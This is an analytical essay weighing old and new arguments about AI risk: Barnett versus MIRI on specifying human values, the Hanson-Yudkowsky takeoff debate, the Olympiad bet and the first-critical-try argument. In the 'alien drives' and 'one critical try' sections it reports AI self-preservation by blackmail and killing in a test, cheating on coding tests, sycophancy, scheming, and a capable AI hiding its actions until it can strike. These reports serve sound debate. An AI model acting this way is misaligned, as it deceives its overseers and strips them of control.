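Barnett warns at the top of the post that he is not claiming MIRI expected AI to be ignorant of human values. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people or that anyone has completely solved specification. He thinks that whether MIRI's arguments were mistaken ten years earlier matters little compared with what MIRI argues now, but he wants people to acknowledge when the evidence has changed.

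He expected the reply that judging outcomes as well as an ordinary person is not good enough. He thinks this standard is higher than the one MIRI once set. In the parable, Yudkowsky wrote of a finite message that would describe all the judgments "you would make", which suggests the judgments of an ordinary person. In a much later essay, Yudkowsky said he was not asking for perfect values and would settle for an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone.

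Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any similar task. He said he might be interested in betting, on precise agreed terms, against anyone who doubted that such systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

All three answered in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as which answers people would approve of. Barnett objected that he had explicitly said he was not claiming otherwise, and at least one reader agreed that Yudkowsky had missed the distinction between knowledge inside a machine and a function that people can use. Barnett admitted that he had added his clearest paragraph on that distinction after Yudkowsky read the piece, although the earlier version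 made the same point in other words.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the head of the old parable. He wrote that it concerns how much a superintelligence would have to want, which is separate from what it could predict, and that the parable is not about an AI. In a longer comment, he supposed that a full description of what people want takes 13,333 bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, though the true figure might be anything from a hundred to a billion. Somebody has to get those bits into the machine's preferences. The parable leaves open how hard that is, and it might be as easy as typing in the 13,333 answers. Getting the same information into the machine's beliefs is a different matter, and in 2007 he would have said that a superintelligence could "OBVIOUSLY" do it.

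Yudkowsky can treat a hundred bits and a billion as roughly the same problem because the chance of getting even 100 bits right by luck alone is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. One commenter noticed that if 100 bits are already hopeless, a machine whose goals came about by luck would be just as unlikely to end up with some quite simple goal that people had chosen for it. The complexity of human values then matters little to the argument, which depends instead on the premise that nobody knows how to steer a machine towards any chosen goal.

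A second commenter put Barnett's case in the same terms, and Barnett accepted the summary. Once a language model exists, a very short message can point to human values by saying to call the model and ask it what is good. Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks that phoning a stranger solves alignment. He wanted an explanation of how GPT-4 helps make progress on the problem. Another reader objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking. That seems right about speed and context, but it doesn't explain why the machine would act on the advice, which was Bensinger's question.

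Bensinger also gave a reason why caring should be harder to produce than understanding. Reality corrects false beliefs, since a machine that reasons badly about one subject will probably reason badly about others and do worse in training. But a machine that does not value human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics. A critic answered that developers decide what training rewards, so they can punish bad conduct as consistently as factual errors. Bensinger replied that a machine might want something unrelated, such as more digits of pi, and behave well because it believes good behaviour will help it get them. Training would reward that machine as much as a sincere one.

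Soares came closest to answering Barnett on Barnett's own terms. He wrote that the hard part of specification is finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can, rather than knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. To take an invented example, suppose a judge rates plans correctly 999 times out of 1,000. That is excellent for everyday questions, but if a machine searches a million plans for the highest rating, they will include about a thousand that the judge rates wrongly. If some of those are terrible plans with superb ratings, the search will favour them. Tests of GPT-4 on ordinary dilemmas therefore give little evidence of how well it would judge plans in such a search.

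One reader suspected that the two sides meant different things by "human values". On this account, Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people report when asked, while MIRI meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply the first kind of values, as can any passer-by, but working out the second kind might take as much original thought as new science does. Barnett granted that Yudkowsky's full ambition was of the second kind, but noted that Yudkowsky had advised first building a limited machine to carry out a single important task without terrible side effects, and that even this was described on Arbital as "insanely difficult". Such a machine needs only a fair idea of what people would object to, which GPT-4 largely has.

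The three did concede a point about timing. Barnett quotes Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line. A defender noted that the writer was thinking in decades, by comparison with the progress of chess programs, so the remark may still come true.

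### Which reading the old texts support

Neither side has produced a passage in which MIRI predicts that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Several passages written well before language models state the opposite, and the distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it predates 2023. In the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning, Soares warns that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda makes the same point with an analogy: people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

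The same documents also present specification as a serious problem. Soares's warning about extracting preferences appears in the paper whose abstract says that understanding is not enough. The 2017 agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out human intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It then suggests that a system might learn values from examples, the approach developers later took, just as a system can learn to recognize pictures of cats although nobody can write a rule that picks them out. Yudkowsky had been more pessimistic in 2008, writing that the real problem was communication, that no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good", and that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labelled examples.

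The old texts support the claim that getting an AI to care was always a hard part of the problem, but not the stronger claim that it was the only hard part. Barnett quotes Soares as having "long said" that most of alignment lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. That may be an accurate memory of what he said to colleagues, but in the 2017 talk he named both jobs as the critical work without ranking one far above the other. Soares also recalled remarks by Yudkowsky that would show the argument had never changed, but added that he hadn't looked them up. By the standard for memories of old forecasts, that recollection can't count as evidence until somebody checks it.

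Soares and Bensinger both explained the emphasis as a matter of teaching. Soares said he usually began with the fragility of human values because most audiences needed that step first. Bensinger said MIRI meant the cauldron example as a puzzle for theorists, who could not write down even a simple formal description of a process that fills a bucket and does no harm, and not as a forecast of what an early AI would do with a bucket. Soares's 2017 talk does contain qualifications, such as "if the system is smart enough" to see that people might switch it off. These predate GPT-4, so nobody added them to protect the argument from evidence about that model. But neither the talk nor the later replies specify how smart that is. Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of making a machine pursue its intended goal.

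Readers who knew the old material well were divided. One, shown passages from 2008, thought MIRI's view might have shifted between then and 2013, but clearly remembered "the problem is getting it to care" as a common refrain after that. Another retracted a belief on the community's behalf, writing that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and that by 2023 language models had done it. The same reader found it implausible for Yudkowsky to deny that the parable was about AI. Yudkowsky is literally right, because the Pump is a time machine, but he compared its endless patches with programming an expert system and later confirmed that the parable's point was part of a larger argument about superintelligence.

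The order of events matters more than the wording. Another reader who answered Yudkowsky described the old predicament this way: a machine has to understand people before it can care about them, but any machine able to understand them would already be dangerous enough to kill them. Language models changed that order, because they understand people reasonably well and cannot yet kill everyone. Developers can now try to train a machine towards values it already understands, and observe the results. The machine may still only pretend to hold those values. But the pessimists of 2007 did not expect developers to have this chance, and replying that a superintelligence would of course understand us does not address that missed expectation.

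### Alien drives or human ones

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put less emphasis on badly worded wishes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue mainly from the way developers train AI. Nobody watching natural selection could easily have predicted that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. They argue that nobody can predict what a trained machine will want once it has more power either, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

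Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because evolution can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is closer to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed animal breeding as a better analogy than wild evolution. He suggests that if people carefully bred other people to be friendly, those they bred would probably stay friendly across the range of behaviour now seen in humans, and might stop being friendly only far beyond it. His view lies between the other two, since it implies that training is fairly reliable at first and doubtful at great extremes. None of the three analogies shows how far beyond human ability a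 machine trained today would have to go before it stopped behaving as it was trained to.

The book's online appendix offers six lines of evidence that AIs have "alien drives", which overlap with helpfulness only in part:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
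- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts and contradict the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every behaviour on the list is distinctly human. Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They argue that the list therefore supports a theory of "human drives", and add that the behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is among people.

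This is a good reply to the word "alien", but a weaker one to the worry behind the list, because pessimism doesn't depend on the machines being strange. The first two items fit instrumental convergence, which applies to strange and familiar goals alike. In the cheating case, a program that passes its tests without doing the job satisfies the letter of the request and misses the point, somewhat as the broom did. But a cheat usually knows what the examiner wanted, so the case fits Bensinger's "knows but doesn't care" better than it fits a failure to specify. It is also slight evidence against Barnett's 2023 prediction.

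Barnett and his colleagues cite no earlier forecast of theirs that models would blackmail people or praise Hitler, so they may have fitted their explanation to this human-like misconduct afterwards. Barnett's 2023 post predicts models that do what users intend. An optimist could have expected trained models to copy human vices along with human virtues, but he did not say so there. The theory of human drives is also compatible with almost any conduct, since people have done nearly everything. Only conduct that no person would show would count against it. Barnett and colleagues discuss one candidate, the strange behaviour that users can provoke with inputs designed to defeat a model's training. They argue that it shows little about superintelligent AIs, because nobody has reason to expect such AIs to operate among inputs chosen to trip them up.

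That reply is hard to reconcile with Barnett's earlier argument. In 2023 he suggested that people might use a language model as the value function for a machine that maximizes its score. Such a machine would search for the inputs that the model rates most highly, including any it rates highly by mistake, so it would in effect select inputs that the model misjudges. Barnett answers this in his 2024 exchange with Yudkowsky, where he argues that checking a plan tends to be easier than devising one and that people can use simpler tools to help them check, so the supervisor almost always stays in control. If he is right, the danger is manageable, but his argument then depends on that further claim, and he cannot simply set the peculiar inputs aside.

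### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

The larger charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of deep learning makes no testable predictions about any system short of superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade biscuits is plotting to poison the office. That is possible, but they think nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

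The comparison assumes part of what it needs to prove. People trust the co-worker because they have known many people, very few of them poisoners, but they have no similar experience of machines much cleverer than themselves. The essay also accuses the theory both of "most naturally" predicting murderous plots, which people don't observe, and of predicting nothing. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the evidence so far counts against the theory, but if the theory predicts nothing, the pleasant conversations can't count against it. The charitable way to combine them is to say that the theory looks wrong on its natural reading and makes no predictions on the reading its authors now defend.

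Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar difficulty with their six cases. Suppose two invented hypotheses, "alien" and "nice", are equally likely, and a test catches a model misbehaving 20% of the time if it is alien and 5% of the time if it is nice. One bad result raises the probability of "alien" from 50% to 80%, while one good result lowers it only to about 46%. So it is reasonable to give a rare bad result more weight than a common good one. But good results are still evidence, and ten independent ones in a row would lower the probability from 50% to about 15%. People can reasonably disagree about whether millions of polite conversations amount to ten independent tests or barely one, since training for politeness influenced all of them.

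Yudkowsky's general defence is that people can sometimes predict where a process will end more easily than the steps on the way. In a separate discussion of MIRI's views, Barnett called this a cop-out. A defender gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within the hour. A critic replied that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. The atom shows that such predictions are possible, but physicists know its half-life from measuring vast numbers of other atoms, and nobody has such a record for superintelligences.

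The book's supplement makes the surviving claim more precise but no easier to test. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* accepts that human concepts might become part of whatever drives an AI, and that some faintly related concepts might even last into superintelligence. It denies that this would be enough, because "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target." The theory is therefore compatible with an AI that has some recognizably human motives and with one that has none.

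A comment under *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, which revisits the list of reasons for doom that Yudkowsky published in 2022, suggests a way to avoid the dispute about what people meant. The commenter, who had spent a lot of time with MIRI's writing, was discussing the speed of AI progress. People now say that MIRI never predicted the most sudden scenario and merely didn't rule it out. The commenter left that question open, but knew that deferring to this writing, as he or she understood it, would have produced bad predictions. The same test could be applied to values. If asked in 2017 whether machines would reliably carry out everyday requests as people intended before they could do original science, a careful reader of the parable and the two talks would probably have said no.

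### The six questions

On the first two questions, the record counts partly against Yudkowsky and Soares. They did write that the difficulty of specifying human values was a reason to fear advanced AI. GPT-4 and its successors are evidence that the everyday version of this problem is easier than it looked, but they provide no evidence about Soares's version, in which the specification has to withstand a very powerful search.

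When Barnett quoted the old claim about specifying human values to Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, all three answered at length. They restated the claim rather than silently dropping it. The restatement is accurate in saying that the old texts treat getting an AI to care about human values as a separate problem, but it plays down what those texts say about specifying the values. Only Bensinger came close to admitting a fault, and only over emphasis and timing.

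When asked for something that the new version rules out, Soares offered a prediction about the next generation of models that can handle images as well as text. Suppose such a model were trained only on data from before 1991, or on data without anything the AI safety community wrote, and then asked what a superintelligent machine ought to do. Soares did not expect it to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially, and a success would not show that the model could safely guide a superintelligence. In the 2024 exchange, a critic, apparently Barnett, asked Yudkowsky whether either of two observations would contradict his theory. The first was a model that is as capable as a 99th-percentile human at long computer-based projects, follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it off or alter it. The second was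 a shop selling strawberries that nanotechnology had copied cell by cell, in a world where AIs do much of the science and everyone is still alive. If Yudkowsky had plainly said yes to the first, it would have made a good test. That test might well be over by now, and the agents that overstepped their limits in 2026 would count as evidence for his view.

By his own account, Yudkowsky's confidence did change, but mostly against success. He counted the possibility that language models might end up at the centre of AI as a small update in favour of success, because sentences that people can read could then be part of the machine's thinking. He counted the arrival of AI through deep learning as a "huge" update against success, because nobody can see how such networks work. This is a proper reason for pessimism, not just a way to get back to his earlier estimate. It would be more persuasive if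 he had said how much the easier specification of human values improved the chances of success by itself, before he counted the bad news that cancelled the improvement.

Barnett has been more open. A year after the post, he wrote that he stood by its content but had been careless in his language, and he offered a new statement of his main point, which he said was not identical to the old one. His prediction about ordinary tasks has done fairly well. Barnett and colleagues can point to models becoming far more compliant from GPT-1 to GPT-5, though the cheating on coding tasks counts against them. The theory of human drives came after the behaviour it explains, and nobody has tested a prediction from it because its authors haven't said what an AI would have to do to count as alien. In the discussion of MIRI's views, Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at less than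 about 20%, and he thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%. The 2025 essay calls sycophancy and cheating "certainly concerning" but gives no number, so readers can't tell whether the six cases changed his estimate.

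## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky also argued at length about how fast AI would improve with an optimist, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated the question during the last months of 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later collected their posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and some related papers in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself, uses the improvement to improve itself again, and within weeks or even hours becomes far cleverer than anything else.

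Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected thinking machines to transform the economy, probably within the century, but Hanson denied that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. This disagreement matters for the risk because nobody would have time to correct a machine that overtook everyone in a week, whereas many competing machines might keep one another in check.

### A chain reaction or a growing economy

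Yudkowsky's main argument was mathematical. Let y be an AI's ability and t the time. If programmers improve the AI at a steady rate m, then y = mt and its ability grows linearly. If the AI improves itself, and gets better at doing so as its ability grows, then dy/dt = my and its ability grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He thought that a mind rewriting its own methods would contain many such feedback loops, so its progress would either die out or accelerate sharply. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a "keyhole" that he thought AI was unlikely to pass through.

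A commenter objected that m can take any value. If m is 0.14 per year, ability doubles about every five years and takes 33 years to grow a hundredfold. If m is 0.14 per hour, the same growth takes 33 hours. The keyhole for a slow takeoff is also wider than the word suggests. Suppose dy/dt = 0.14y^p, with time in years, where p is below 1 if returns diminish and above 1 if they increase. Growing a hundredfold then takes about 42 years when p is 0.9 and about 26 years when p is 1.1. Growth over decades would be a slow takeoff by Yudkowsky's definition, so he needed some further reason to expect a very fast loop.

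Yudkowsky said that human evolution only "lightly suggests" a jump. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and build nothing comparable to human technology, so a few last changes to a mind's design might make an enormous difference. He also imagined a slowly improving AI seizing poorly defended computers across the internet. The extra computing power might make its improvement run away without any new idea, just as adding uranium to a pile can make it critical. He expected the real foom once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

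Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge when it could dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned for this kind of self-improvement, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

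Hanson then listed factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its rivals, including how much depends on a few crucial design choices, how easily information leaks, and whether competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. This narrowed the dispute a good deal, because they agreed about what would make a takeoff local and disagreed about which of those conditions AI would meet.

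### How the predictions did

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after GPT-4 appeared, searches the book for claims that later events could test. The table lists the main ones, with developments up to 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does progress come from? | About ten deep insights, perhaps only one or two | Mostly many small improvements | Many small improvements to a few general methods |
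| How much computing power does AI need? | Little: a desktop from 1996 might run a human-level mind | A lot: most successes come when hardware gets cheaper | Developers spent enormous sums on large training runs |
| Do rival projects benefit from each other's advances? | Rarely, because their designs differ too much | Increasingly, as designs converge | Most large projects adopted similar neural networks, and several stayed close together |
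| Is Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, promising? | No | Yes | General learning methods overtook it |
| Will emulations, meaning scanned brains run on computers, come first? | No | Slightly more likely than hand-coded AI | Nobody has built a human brain emulation |

The reviewer gives Hanson a slight lead overall, mainly because of computing power. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, which would have astonished anyone who believed Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wins on Cyc and gets a little credit on emulations, though both men had said they were very uncertain about dates.

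Commenters disputed the verdict on sharing. One pointed out that language models can hardly pass knowledge to each other directly, except when one trains on another's output, and a second said that developers mostly retrain from scratch. Yudkowsky had predicted that individual AIs would have this kind of difficulty. But methods have spread easily between companies, as Hanson expected, and this seems more important for the takeoff question, since a project can't keep a long lead if its rivals can copy its methods.

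It is harder to tell who was right about the importance of human knowledge. Hanson wrote that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Cyc's founder thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts. The leading projects had no need to. Yet GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, so accumulated human content turned out to be valuable. Language models combine a fairly simple general design, which fits Yudkowsky's view, with vast content and computing, which fits Hanson's. Another commenter split the credit similarly, siding with Yudkowsky on the early arrival of very general AI and with Hanson on the importance of computing, capital and large projects that sell to the world.

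### What Yudkowsky said next

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games. It became superhuman in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence against Hanson, because centuries of human expertise had proved unnecessary. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument had been mostly about self-improvement, but he now said that a better and simpler design could produce something like foom without it. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against its speed, because events had turned out more extreme than his own position.

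Yudkowsky openly admitted the error, but it didn't weaken his core belief because he had erred toward too little alarm. His restatement also relied on Go, a narrow case with fixed rules in which a program can play millions of games against itself. Nobody can do that with a war or a clinical trial. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked anyone who relied on it to write down the assumption that even a very fast mind would learn slowly about the real world, and then to watch for evidence against it. Optimists should accept that request, and pessimists should expect to be asked to do the same with their own assumptions.

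Two of Yudkowsky's later remarks hold up less well. Around 2021, he recalled having told Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and he said that GPT-3 had generalized even more than he had argued it should. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" does not turn up that remark, though Yudkowsky did predict in it that human-level AI would work across many domains. He also attributed the huge amount of computing used for recent AI to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", meaning that somebody clever enough could still have managed with far less. He accepted that large training runs would probably continue if AI arrived soon, which in effect gives up the forecast. He still holds that there is an undiscovered method that needs less computing, but this claim predicts nothing that anyone can check at present.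 It is an ad hoc rescue unless he says when somebody should find the method.

Yudkowsky was still willing to make a prediction about speed. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In September 2021, in comments that he and Christiano published, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so a few years at that rate would refute him. Years of ordinary growth would be little evidence for his view, though, because people who think AI is overrated expect the same.

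Yudkowsky also said that after any fast takeoff someone would find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it, just as the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical precursor an hour before. If he is right, gradual improvement in AI systems is weak evidence that their effects will be gradual. His point about thresholds is fair, but it leaves evidence from the world economy as almost the only thing that could prove him wrong in advance, and he expected regulators to hold the economy back whatever AI could do.

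In *3rd discussion*, Richard Ngo, another participant in the 2021 discussions, compared Yudkowsky's old claims about self-improvement with his newer ones about machines that plan towards goals. Ngo thought that in both, Yudkowsky took one powerful abstraction and inferred a dramatic jump, with little time for people to learn and prepare. Ngo asked for successful advance predictions to show whether the idea was precise or just a suggestive metaphor. In a published exchange with Rohin Shah, a more hopeful safety researcher, Yudkowsky replied that his idea was more like probability theory than Newton's gravity, so nobody should demand that it yield a prediction like that of Neptune. Probability theory forecasts nothing by itself, so someone who uses it to forecast sudden ruin has added claims about the world, and those can be wrong. Shah expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually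 until they amounted to real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

Yudkowsky noted evidence on both sides as it came in. In October 2021 he posted what he called an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later, in a conversation he and Christiano published, he wrote that the reports about the game-playing program EfficientZero, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI.

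### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a bet that would be resolved before the end of the world, but had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky suggested three events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years. Christiano did not expect such salaries, nor did he expect spending on that scale before AI became dangerous. They agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems.

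Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, sets out the terms of their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold and did not raise it, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

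If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence over Christiano, because he had given that outcome twice the probability (log₂ 2 = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies that he thought a medal about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. This exchange is very close to the reputational bets that Tetlock and his colleagues recommend.

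In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Google announced the same score. The wording caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. Christiano discussed this on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter under the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

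Yudkowsky won the bet, but his win is weaker evidence about takeoff than the planned update suggests. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated proof, so there was no trend for a sudden advance to break. OpenAI's and Google's models each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. As Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out, those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. The tie between OpenAI and Google also looks more like the world Hanson describes, where information leaks between projects, than like one project racing ahead.

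### What Hanson said next

Within three years, Hanson conceded a little about Cyc. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate, he allowed that the project might not have enough content yet, or might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format. But he mostly restated his earlier position. His explanation protected his belief that content matters more than design, and it ruled out very little until he said what the right format would be. His other reasons in the same post have held up better, especially his remark that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously.

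Hanson answered Yudkowsky's claims about AlphaGo Zero within days. He wrote that the program was one more simple and general tool, and that software for broad purposes had always needed complicated combinations of many tools. His view had always allowed quick progress on narrow tasks. He added that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries, an estimate that looks much too long given what general models have since learned to do. More usefully, he said the complexity of AI systems that were both broad and capable would count as evidence.

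Language models are the broadest systems anyone has built, and both men can cite them as support. The design fits in a short program, while the trained network contains billions of learned numbers. If Hanson calls those numbers content, he can say that the complexity is there. Yudkowsky can say that one general method produced all of it. Neither had specified in advance which kind of complexity would count.

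Hanson has kept arguing publicly against a sudden takeoff rather than silently dropping his view. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a new version of his objection to a takeoff by a single small team, from his book on emulations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again describes intelligence as a collection of many tools that are not fully general. His own list of appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes interviews about AI risk in November 2022 and August 2023. As for emulations, he never said they were certain to come first, and we can't say he dropped his claim about them without checking whether he took it back in any of those interviews.

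The same caution applies to other optimists. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania cites an essay in which Hanson observes that people who looked at AI risk and found it minor tended to move on, while those who found it alarming kept writing. We can infer someone's interests from such silence, but not whether their old arguments have survived.

It is also hard to tell whether Hanson's core belief changed. The reviewer who scored the debate put Hanson's estimate of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but added that the two seem to mean different things by "doom". In the AI Impacts conversation, Hanson says that AI is not likely to destroy much more value than other possible futures would, and one of his 2023 interviews was headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Someone who regards AIs as descendants may accept a future that a pessimist would call a catastrophe.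 Hanson's optimism therefore depends partly on his values, and slow AI progress could not confirm that part of it.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 argument that alignment must work "on the first try" does not depend on a sudden takeoff. They divide the history of AI into a period before, when a machine is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and a period after, when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period.

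Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp division. They imagine people genetically engineering their descendants to be smarter over many generations. The last generation could easily defeat all unenhanced people, but earlier generations would have had many chances to notice problems and adjust. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a similar middle range of power, as in their comparison with Microsoft.

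Both sides can be partly right. If machines become strong enough to win, there must be a first time when one could, however slowly they got there. Slow growth changes how much people know by then. Evidence from machines of intermediate strength is useful if a machine that can almost win behaves like one that can, but much less useful if the weaker machine behaves well only because it expects to lose. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would bide its time, and one able to hide everything would strike.

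This argument defeats the optimists only if nearly every dangerous system in the middle range waits until it can succeed. With many models of varying skill, some should try too early and get caught, and more should do so the longer the middle period lasts. Yudkowsky answered that developers would see the warnings and still not know how to fix the cause, or that someone more careless would carry on anyway. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineers and institutions, and it no longer follows from the existence of a threshold alone.

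The 2025 argument predicts less about the speed of AI progress than the 2008 one. The 2008 argument made it unlikely that several companies would improve AI in small steps over many years, at enormous expense. The 2025 argument fits that gradual progress and a sudden takeoff equally well. It does rule out a superintelligence that turns on humanity, fails, and leaves people able to try again, but nobody can test that safely.

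Dropping a premise from an argument isn't automatically an ad hoc rescue, and the threshold supports Yudkowsky's conclusion whether takeoff is fast or slow. He never retracted his belief in a sudden takeoff, and the book's reply is for readers who doubt it. But a slow takeoff would give developers more chances to learn, so anyone who becomes more confident of one should become at least a little less confident of catastrophe. He and Soares could make the newer argument testable by naming an ability, such as telling a test from real use, and saying that they expect training methods that worked on weaker models to stop working once models have it.

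### AI that does AI research

One prediction from the 2008 debate still applies to the near future. Yudkowsky expected the real foom when an AI could do AI theory. For example, he said, it would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook. A commenter pointed out that waiting for such an AI might give people years or decades of warning. Models in 2026 could probably draft a passable new edition, and no foom has followed. But Yudkowsky also wrote about doing theory the way human researchers do, which is a higher bar and a fairer test of his prediction.

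AI has moved some way towards a sudden takeoff. By 2026 models were writing most of the code at at least one leading developer and doing a growing share of the research, while people still chose what to work on. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own measurements. Progress was fast, but no company had left all the others behind, which is what Hanson's view implies for this stage.

The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds things up. If AI takes over 80% of a research team's work and does it instantly, the people still need as long as before for the other 20%, so the team can go at most five times as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. If the share rises steadily, the speedup could therefore be modest for years and very large near the end. The share might also stall at 90% because experiments take time or computers run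 short. Both possibilities would have looked much the same in 2026. A better test is whether the company whose models do the most research pulls further ahead of its rivals each year. Yudkowsky's theory implies that it should, while Hanson's implies that the others will catch up.

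## LeCun and Pinker on safeguards

The speed of AI progress would matter less if people could rely on developers to install safeguards that work. Before language models, many optimists trusted developers to do this. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Pinker argued much the same.

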